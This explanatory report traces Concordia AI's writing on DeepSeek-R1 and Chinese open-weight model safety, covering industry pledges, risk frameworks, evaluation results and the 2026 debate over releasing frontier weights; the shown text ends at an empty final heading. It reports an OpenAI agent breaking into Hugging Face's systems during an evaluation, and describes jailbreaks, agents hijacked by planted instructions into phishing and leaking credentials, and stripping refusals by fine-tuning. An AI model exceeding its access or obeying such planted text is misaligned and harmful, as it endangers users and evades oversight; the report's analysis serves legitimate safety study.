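# Concordia AI on DeepSeek and the safety of Chinese open-weight models

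## The release of DeepSeek-R1 and Concordia AI's first reading, January to June 2025

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. It advises Chinese companies and officials and reports on Chinese AI safety to readers abroad, mainly through its English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, builds large language models and publishes them for anyone to download. In January 2025 it released R1, which was close in ability to the best models American companies then sold, and the safety of freely downloadable Chinese models became an international issue. Over the next few months, Concordia wrote a good deal about the promises, policies and arguments surrounding R1, but very little about the model itself.

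Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, described how he entered the field in *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He began at Tsinghua University, became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which started at Oxford, and around 2019 advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He said Concordia takes part in national standards committees, consults for government bodies, helps AI developers write and apply safety frameworks, and brings together experts from China and abroad.

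Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) stated in *The State of AI Safety in China* that no government or political group funds Concordia, and that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They did not name the companies. They also reported that Concordia holds a post as deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of the China AI Industry Alliance, which later launched the AI Safety Commitments described below. The fees and the post are reasons for caution when Concordia praises Chinese companies or the alliance.

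### Open weights, guardrails and marginal risk

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training sets and a fairly short program uses to produce text. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. With a closed model, the company keeps the file on its own servers and lets people send in questions. Chinese writers usually call open-weight models "open source", even when the developer does not release the training data.

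After publishing a model's weights, the developer can take down its own page, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded or stop them from sharing those copies.

Downloading a model also leaves out the safeguards that run on a closed model provider's servers, where the provider can screen questions and answers, watch for patterns of abuse and suspend accounts. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse certain requests, but its new owner can train it to stop refusing. Knowledge that a developer has tried to remove may also come back. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* summarised work by researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University, who found that many methods for making a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge only suppress it, so a little retraining brings it back.

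Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. If an older open model or a textbook already gives an attacker the same help, the new model adds little. The measure suits a single decision better than a series of them, because every release joins the baseline for the next one. A developer can therefore defend each release as adding little risk, even if together they add a lot. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. In a March 2025 essay described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, researchers at Alibaba's research institute proposed asking whether an open model brings risks beyond those of closed models. By that test, an open model can add risk even when it is no more capable than a closed one, because the closed model still has its provider's filters.

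### R1, and what Concordia wrote about it

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. According to the University of Sydney's *DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek made R1 by modifying its earlier model V3 with reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and reached about the level of OpenAI's o1 from the year before. DeepSeek used the same technique to give reasoning ability to small open models that run on home computers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use or modification.

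R1's price attracted as much attention as its ability. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Charles Mok of Stanford University wrote that the price was a small fraction of what OpenAI charged, and noted that the chipmaker Nvidia lost 18% of its market value, or $589 billion, on 27 January. DeepSeek had developed R1 while the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Many people had expected an open Chinese model this capable to take longer.

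Concordia's newsletter has no item on R1 in number 19, which covers January to March 2025, or in numbers 20 and 21, which run to the end of May. There is no known separate Concordia statement on the model from those months, although Concordia also publishes in Chinese and may have written more there. The newsletter covers policy documents, safety research and expert opinion more than product launches, which may be enough to explain the omission.

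Concordia AI does mention DeepSeek in passing, usually as a cause of something else. At China's annual legislative meetings, held from 4 to 11 March, the government's work report gave AI more space than the year before and mentioned large models and robots for the first time. It did not address AI safety. Concordia AI called the sharper focus on development "predictable given attention on DeepSeek in recent months". It was most encouraged by the state planning agency, which for the first time wrote about building safety and ethics into AI research and applications.

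On 25 April, the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* suggested that the session "could reflect increased interest following the success of DeepSeek". It gave more weight to Xi Jinping's call for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, which it ranked among the most specific references to safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. The link to DeepSeek is a guess from timing, and Concordia also reported evidence against a close link. The official summary mentions no particular type of AI, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public. On this reading, R1 pushed AI up the leadership's agenda, but it is much harder to show that it changed what the leadership wanted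 done about safety.

The same issue has the closest thing to technical evidence on models like R1. Researchers from China and Singapore tested five open reasoning models that handle images as well as text, none of them R1, and compared each with the ordinary model it was built from. Concordia AI reported that jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's refusals, were 37.44% more likely to succeed against the reasoning versions. The gap was far wider for questions about illegal activity, in some cases 25-fold. In about 16% of the cases where the attack corrupted the model's reasoning, the final answer was still safe. The result is relevant to open-weight models because the developers weakened the refusals, apparently without meaning to, by training existing models to reason, and anyone who downloads open weights can do the same.

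Tse made the political case later, in a *Time* magazine article of 13 August 2025, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (Tse, 2025). He disputed the argument, which he had often heard in Washington, that China ignores AI safety and America must therefore race. He cited the April Politburo session, a national emergency plan that lists AI safety next to pandemics and cyberattacks, the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and a half-year in which China issued more national AI standards than in the previous three years. The opening paragraphs, which Concordia reprinted, do not mention DeepSeek.

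These facts refute the claim that China leaves AI unregulated, but they are weaker evidence that it regulates the dangers that most worry critics of open release. Concordia AI had itself pointed out that three national standards for generative AI, finalised in April 2025, list 31 risks under headings such as violation of core socialist values, discrimination and commercial misconduct. An early preparatory document had also named deception, self-replication and biological or chemical weapons, but the drafters removed that reference and never restored it.

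### The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

Four weeks before R1 came out, DeepSeek had made a public promise about safety. On 24 December 2024 it and sixteen other Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the China AI Industry Alliance. Its close partner in this work is a think tank that belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The list includes Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, is not on it. In the English text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), the companies promise to:

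1. name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams, and manage risk through the whole life of a model;
2. have experts attack and test their models before each release or update;
3. protect training data and user data;
4. secure the hardware and software on which their systems run;
5. disclose their safety measures and their models' capabilities, limits and risks;
6. carry out research on frontier safety, including the risks of AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

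The Chinese title helps explain the range of topics, from data protection to uncontrollable agents. The word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" (protection against harm a system may cause) and "security" (protection of the system against attack).

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared the text with the commitments that sixteen AI companies had signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found so much shared language that he thought the Chinese drafters had worked from the Seoul model. The main difference is in red lines, the levels of risk that companies must not cross. The Seoul signatories promised to identify these levels and say what they would do on reaching them, while the Chinese signatories promise only to "define realistic safety risk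 baselines", with no stated consequence. Singer suspected that Beijing, anxious to revive the economy, did not want to appear to restrict companies.

The Chinese text does have a clause on open models, which Singer singled out: signatories will "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". But nobody specified which measures are appropriate. This is a serious gap because developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. A company that discovers a danger in its closed model after release can still tighten its filters. The safety of an open model depends mostly on a threshold set before release, and the Chinese commitments don't include one.

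Concordia AI called the commitments "the strongest collective position yet on AI safety by Chinese industry", but noted that they have no binding enforcement. That description seems fair when compared with earlier joint pledges by Chinese companies. Concordia AI was optimistic because CAICT had asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledges, with details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets. CAICT had also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, referring to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published frameworks. Singer gave another reason to take the voluntary commitments seriously, which was that working groups of the same alliance had produced recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later contributed to binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

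The outcome of the March request is partly known. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference in Shanghai reported that in July 2025 CAICT and the alliance opened a website with short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia found them "relatively generic" and without detail on what individual companies do. No signatory's own reply appears to be public. The site also listed five new signatories, including the phone maker Vivo and the telecoms company ZTE. CAICT presented a revised text that adds a pledge on international cooperation and strengthens the language on misuse in high-risk settings, but does not specify which frontier risks it covers.

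DeepSeek's standing under the revised text is disputed. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A reader replied beneath the article that the supposed second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July how they were implementing the original pledges. Concordia's description doesn't fit either account well. It describes five new companies joining the original seventeen, which included DeepSeek, and disclosures too general to show what any one company did. Outsiders therefore could not check whether DeepSeek had kept its promise to test R1 before release. DeepSeek later published safety results for the model in *Nature*.

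### Western criticism and the Chinese answers

In *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, written in early 2025, Matt Pearl, Julia Brock and Anoosh Kumar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington criticized DeepSeek on two grounds. First, they argued that its models' safety mechanisms were already weak and that users could alter them as freely as any other part of the model. They cited a test by the technology company Cisco in which the model blocked none of the harmful prompts, and a report by the security company Check Point that criminals were using DeepSeek to write software that steals passwords and payment data. Second, they objected that DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, where the law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had already blocked the app or kept it off government devices,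 and they wanted the United States to ban it.

The complaints concern different products, but the essay does not distinguish between them. DeepSeek's app and website send users' data to China, but a company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines sends DeepSeek nothing. The removable safeguards are a problem with the downloaded weights, and a ban on the app would not affect those copies. Safeguards can be removed from any open-weight model, including American ones, so this alone does not show that DeepSeek was careless. The Cisco result is better evidence of carelessness because it concerns the refusals DeepSeek had trained into the model. The Check Point report shows that criminals found the model useful, but it does not establish the marginal risk, which depends on how much they could have done with other tools.

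The best-known Chinese answer came from Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, who spoke on a closed panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at the Paris AI Action Summit on 10 February 2025. She is the most prominent public voice of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, Zhao's report in the *South China Morning Post*, opens by paraphrasing her as saying that open models like DeepSeek's let collaborators find security vulnerabilities more easily. Her wider subject was cooperation between China and the United States. She feared that if the two countries could not work together, "the probability of the machine winning will be high".

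Others in China made the same case with more reservations. In March, Alibaba's and Tencent's research institutes both published essays that praised open models as easier to inspect and audit. The Alibaba researchers acknowledged the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and the Tencent researchers acknowledged the risks of misuse and loss of control once others deploy a model. Both groups wanted developers to share responsibility with others. Concordia AI considered the essays sophisticated, but added that this emphasis on shared responsibility might look like "a way to deflect responsibility and allow for more unrestrained development".

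Fu's argument comes from ordinary software, where it has a good record. Many people read the code, somebody finds a security flaw, the maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because the flaw puts them at risk. Some flaws in language models fit this pattern. If a model writes insecure code or carries a hidden backdoor, the person running it is the victim and has a strong reason to switch to a corrected version. Outside scrutiny also helps the developer improve its next model, and outsiders cannot inspect weights that a company keeps private.

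Patching an open model does not stop someone who runs it themselves and means harm. If researchers discover that a certain phrasing gets instructions for a nerve agent out of a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek can train a new version that refuses, but an attacker can keep the old file and learn the phrasing from the published finding. This problem affected a May 2025 proposal by two legal scholars, Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin, to exempt open-model developers from some liability if, among other conditions, they monitored for misuse and patched flaws that users reported. Concordia AI commented that such measures "may prove difficult or currently impossible to implement in practice". It had the same doubt about the new national standards, which extend content rules to models on users' own devices without any clear means of enforcement.

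The Alibaba proposal to share responsibility with cloud companies and hosting platforms is a partial remedy. When people use an open model through such a service, the host can replace it with a repaired version and add its own filters. The host cannot repair or filter copies that people run themselves, and the small reasoning models that DeepSeek published alongside R1 can be run without a host.

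## What Concordia AI measured and documented, July 2025 to August 2026

In July 2025 Concordia began to publish its own standards and test results alongside its reports on other people's work. Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks. Later that year Concordia launched a platform that scores leading models for danger. The platform rates DeepSeek's models on the same scale as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which helps examine whether Chinese open-weight models are less safe, a question that policy documents and company pledges could not settle.

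The change also meant that Concordia was grading developers while advising some of them, which gave it a reason to be lenient. That conflict of interest remains, although Concordia's first results were not especially favorable to Chinese companies.

### The framework and its warning lines

AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's public website, sorts risks into four groups by the source of the threat:

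- misuse, where people deliberately use a model to do harm;
- loss of control, where a model tends to undermine human control, or where people gradually give up oversight;
- accidents, where an operator or a model makes a mistake in critical infrastructure and one failure sets off others;
- systemic risks, which here means only the harm that arises when widely used AI does not fit existing institutions.

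Evaluators then test models in seven areas: cyberattack, biology and chemistry, persuasion, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by several AI agents working together. The scheming tests check for dishonesty under pressure and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. For self-replication, evaluators check whether a model can copy itself and whether it tends to. Most of the areas concern misuse or loss of control. None of the tests puts a model in charge of something like a power grid, although accidents in critical infrastructure are one of the four groups.

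Evaluators judge each danger by considering the setting in which people will use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. They compare the result with two thresholds. A red line marks intolerable risk, and a lower yellow line serves as an early warning. If a model is below the yellow line, it is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it as usual and keep monitoring it. If it is between the two lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. If it is past the red line, the developer should suspend development. The scheme is based on a principle that Shanghai AI Laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, under which safety and capability should increase at about the same rate, following the diagonal on a graph of one against the other.

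Singling out a red line and stating a consequence for it goes further than the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, which did neither. But the red line does not bind any company.

The zones also rest on the assumption that the developer still controls the model. A developer loses that control when it publishes the weights, so it has to determine the model's zone beforehand. The analysis is also harder, because the developer can measure the model's capabilities but cannot know who will run it or which tools they will connect to it. The cautious course would be to assume a capable attacker and no outside filters.

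AI45Lab has since issued version 1.5, an incremental update with results for newer models, and a public toolkit for running safety tests from more than 25 datasets. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from Concordia and the model developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), wrote a separate *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

### How the monitoring platform scores a model

The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers a narrower range of dangers than the framework: cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked models from 15 developers around the world. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, its purpose was to compare models over time on the same tests, since developers' own safety reports are hard to compare and outside tests usually happen only once.

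Concordia first gives each model a Capability Score in each area, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) that measure dangerous knowledge and skill. It then gives the model a Safety Score, based on benchmarks that measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or answers honestly. Finally, it combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is high for a model that can do a lot of damage and has weak safeguards.

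The Risk Index for biology draws on tests of both capability and safety. In the capability tests, four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, and two, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat experts at planning cloning experiments. GPT-5 was the best model at reading DNA and protein sequences, scoring 71.5, close to the human score of 79. In one safety benchmark, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. The highest biological Risk Index reached by any model rose 38% in a year.

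The same figure rose 31% for cyberattack, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Concordia calls it a cumulative maximum, so it can't fall. One capable model with poor safeguards can raise it even if every other developer improves. This is a sensible way to track danger, since an attacker needs only one model, but a rise doesn't show that the typical model became riskier.

The capability figures are less ambiguous. In a year, the top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of cyberattack knowledge, from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software flaws, and from 25 to 40 on CyBench, a set of hacking competitions. Safeguards varied far more from model to model:

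| Benchmark | What it measures | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 40% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
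| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The two biology rows show how much the results depend on the choice of questions. A developer could look much more careful by reporting only the first row than by reporting only the second. Concordia uses the honesty test as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or intentions. That is a reasonable proxy, but a model that lies in a test may still be bad at escaping human control, and one that recognises the test may be honest only while it is being tested.

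### DeepSeek and open-weight models in the first report

The Risk Indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax in cyberattack, biology and chemistry rose early in the year and then fell, while those of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk, and xAI's Grok, an American model, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk. The ranking therefore does not divide neatly by country. Concordia found that the very best models were mostly closed, but that open-weight and closed models were otherwise about equal in capability and safety. Open-weight models scored notably lower only in biology.

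The parity is evidence against the assumption that developers of open models neglect safety training, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger after release. GPT and Claude models were among the most capable in biology, yet their Risk Indices stayed low, so strong safeguards must count heavily in the index. An open-weight model with the same scores would get the same low index, but anyone with a copy could train the refusals out of it, which would raise its index and leave its capability intact. The platform measures the model as the developer published it, which is close to what the public can use if the model is closed, but users can modify an open one.

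Reasoning models had much higher Capability Scores than ordinary models and about the same Safety Scores. This result is milder than that of the Chinese and Singaporean researchers who had found reasoning versions easier to jailbreak than the models they were built on. Still, a more capable model with the same level of safety has a higher Risk Index, and the wide distribution of R1's training method made such models easier to build.

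### DeepSeek's own test of R1, and the American one

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*, with a safety evaluation attached. The company compared R1 with other leading models on public benchmarks and on its own questions, in several languages and under jailbreak attack. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adding DeepSeek's risk control system improved the rating considerably. DeepSeek conceded that jailbreaks could get dangerous material out of R1, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. It also conceded that others could fine-tune a public model until its protections failed.

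This disclosure was unusually frank for a Chinese developer at the time, though it came eight months after the release. The better rating applies only to DeepSeek's own service, while downloaded copies get the moderate rating.

The United States government published a much harsher assessment on 30 September. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

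CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by planting instructions that divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models. In the simulated tests they sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often this happened. Unlike the jailbreak problem, this flaw can largely be fixed by releasing a corrected version, because the victim is usually the person running the agent and has a reason to install it.

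The report had a political purpose. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Besides security, CAISI faulted DeepSeek on performance, cost and the repetition of Communist Party narratives. It found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, which challenged DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. DeepSeek is not known to have replied in public.

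The jailbreak gap of 94% to 8% is too large to dismiss as a quirk of presentation, but the choice of comparison matters more. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose GPT and Claude families were the only ones that consistently scored above 80 against jailbreaks in Concordia's tests. CAISI therefore measured DeepSeek against the strongest safeguards in the industry. A comparison that included Grok would have been more representative of American models. One of the four, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If the jailbreak test used it as a reference, open release alone cannot excuse DeepSeek's result.

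DeepSeek's evaluation and CAISI's conflict less than they appear to, because DeepSeek's moderate rating summarises many kinds of test, while CAISI's 94% comes from jailbreaks, a weakness DeepSeek had acknowledged. DeepSeek has since replaced every model involved. When CAISI tested the successor, V4 Pro, NIST described DeepSeek V4 as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. V4 Pro scored 90% on a test of advanced science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on a software test that CAISI had built. The 2025 safety figures should not be applied to V4, but they still describe the old weights, which remain in circulation. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

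### The 2026 reports

Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, found that the trends had diverged, with safeguards against misuse improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. Concordia's *AI Safety in China* summarized this result in the report's title. One plausible reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a question about nerve agents and can easily check whether the training worked. It is harder to train a model to be honest when it has a reason not to be, and harder to check whether that training worked.

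The improvement matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because malicious users will train refusals away. But ordinary users who download a model also get any tendency it has to deceive, without knowing it is there.

On 19 July Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed what it called a "key threshold". The largest rise in the 2025 report was 50% over a year. Models had become much more capable in the meantime, especially at hacking, but some of the increase could come from new tests or a new way of calculating the index in version 2.0. In the announcement, Concordia did not equate the threshold with the red lines of the 2025 framework, past which a developer is supposed to stop.

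### What companies do before release

The yearly *State of AI Safety in China* reports show that the field has grown quickly. In the spring of 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models and 11 key research groups. Tse put the number of groups at 31 in the 2025 edition. The July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to about one paper in ten.

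Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, so the count is weak evidence of what companies do. A developer can release a model without using any of this research, and a university group has no say in the decision. Independent groups also have little influence. EconoTimes cites an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk by Nick Corvino, who wrote that they have "basically no money" and that commercial safety providers depend on customers who will pay. This is partly why an organisation like Concordia ends up working for the companies it assesses.

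Chinese companies test their consumer-facing AI products before launch because the law requires it. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tse for The Cognitive Revolution, considered this rule stronger than any American requirement, though roughly on par with what leading American companies do anyway. The rule is good evidence against the claim that Chinese developers release whatever they like. That evidence is weaker for open-weight models, because a rule about consumer products fits DeepSeek's app better than it fits model weights posted for download.

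Chinese companies give away their weights and publish their methods, and China had declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips even when Washington allowed the sale. Labenz took this as a sign that the country was not racing for the most powerful AI at any cost. Openness is hard to reconcile with a secret race but compatible with a commercial one, since free weights are a quick way to win users abroad, as DeepSeek's download figures suggest. Tse said that technology companies and policymakers are far more intertwined in Chinese cities than Silicon Valley is with Washington, and that their views on policy may be more coherent as a result. If so, officials were probably sympathetic to the companies' habit of releasing weights, and the companies would quickly learn if officials changed their minds.

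*AI Safety in China #26*, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported that 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents in early February 2026, under the same industry alliance as the 2024 pledges. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Loss of control was also the area where Concordia saw no progress.

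Individual companies still disclosed little. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators. They relied mostly on public documents and used a survey to fill the gaps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey. Neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes little will score badly under this method. But outsiders need to see the tests before an open-weight model is released, because its weights cannot be recalled, and DeepSeek published its report on R1 too late for that.

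## The Chinese debate on whether to keep releasing the strongest models, July to October 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. AKE's *China* (2026) reported that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that within a day K3 had also overtaken Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for frontend coding, the programming of what users see on a screen. It was the first Chinese model to lead that leaderboard. The closer an open model is to the frontier, the harder it is to argue that releasing it adds little risk, because fewer existing models could give an attacker the same help.

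Chinese officials were discussing limits before K3 came out. Closed-door talks on foreign access to the country's best models began in June, led by the Commerce Ministry, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. On 8 July Reuters reported that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options went as far as barring the public release of the most advanced models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Officials had not settled on any of them. Reuters also reported, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, that officials had discussed making the leak or theft of Chinese AI technology a national security offence and limiting who may fund AI start-ups. Those two ideas have more to do with keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands than with preventing misuse, so fear of misuse was probably only part of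 the motive.

On 17 July Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before. He told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about how fast AI was advancing and stressed that it must remain controllable. He did not say what to do when the two aims conflict. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told visitors from the Asia Society, an American non-profit, that the government was not pressing them to close their models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) nevertheless judged that the consensus for open weights might be less durable than the companies believed. The leaders' account is consistent with the Reuters report, since a ministry can ask companies about options without pressing for one, but the leaders also had commercial reasons to reassure foreigners.

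Concordia put open weights on the agenda of its forum at the conference, along with recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and global governance. The speakers included Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, and Yoshua Bengio. Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and especially of the risks from frontier models. On 30 September Gabriel Wagner, who writes much of the newsletter, published an essay for Concordia AI, *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?* He weighed the risks against the benefits, an approach that fits the Chinese debate well because the same people and companies often argue both sides.

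### The case for openness

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level programs that make models run fast on chips, argued for openness for reasons that had little to do with national policy. In a blog post of 13 September, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), he described one possible future in which AI raises everybody's standard of living, and another in which a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second, and concluded that the most advanced AI should go to everyone "in an open and cheap way".

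This argument is about the concentration of power and doesn't address misuse. It is also stronger on price than on independence. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has, so most people will use it through a hosting company. Competition between hosts keeps the price down, and a company or government that runs K3 on its own servers does gain independence from the developer.

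China's shortage of advanced chips is another reason for openness. Users of an open model can run it on their own hardware, so the developer doesn't have to supply the computing power to serve them all. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* connects openness with the bans on exporting computing hardware to China, and adds that openness expands China's own chip industry and spreads Chinese technical standards to poorer countries. On Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast*, analysts said that people in China had spent 15 years hoping a Chinese set of technologies would catch on abroad as an alternative to the American one. Open models have come closest to fulfilling that hope.

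Xi is the most prominent advocate of access for poorer countries. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in the city and promises to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor states. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Xi promoted a China-led open-source grouping at the summit of BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies. *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, compared building on an open model to owning a house instead of renting a room, and put total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. Such promises make it harder for Beijing to close the best models later, because the countries that accepted the promises would be the first to lose out.

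Moonshot argued that open-weight models help defenders by letting more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. In July, during an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most of the world's open models. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, in its response, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). Defenders benefit from running a model on their own machines because they don't have to send records of a break-in to another company. But an attacker who runs the same model locally also escapes scrutiny, so the incident shows that open models help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers.

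### The case for limits

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, ranked the dangers of AI in an essay published in September. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, he ranked threats to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" first. Cyber threats came second, because AI could make it much easier to harvest sensitive data. He did not mention human extinction. Thorbecke discussed the essay alongside a demonstration in which researchers at Calif, a Californian security company, simulated a major breach of WeChat, the app on which much of daily life in China depends. Tencent has since dealt with the flaw. The demonstration helps explain why a Chinese security official might want limits on Chinese models, since anyone who downloads one can use it to attack Chinese systems.

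People who warn about biological misuse are less visible. Concordia AI reported in its newsletter of 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks and loss of control. This warning goes beyond the national standards of 2025, from which the drafters had removed the reference to biological and chemical weapons. Concordia devoted its next issue to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the previous version, published in September 2025, had already responded to reasoning models and the worldwide spread of open-source models. The committee's earlier frameworks were not legally binding, but they indicate what later standards may cover.

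The strongest argument for limits is that nobody can recall published weights. K3's size reduces the risk a little, because few attackers own machines that can run it, although they can rent them. Smaller models need less hardware. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August but held back because it considered the model dangerous, has 320 billion parameters and would fit on one well-equipped server in a compressed format.

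### What developers did

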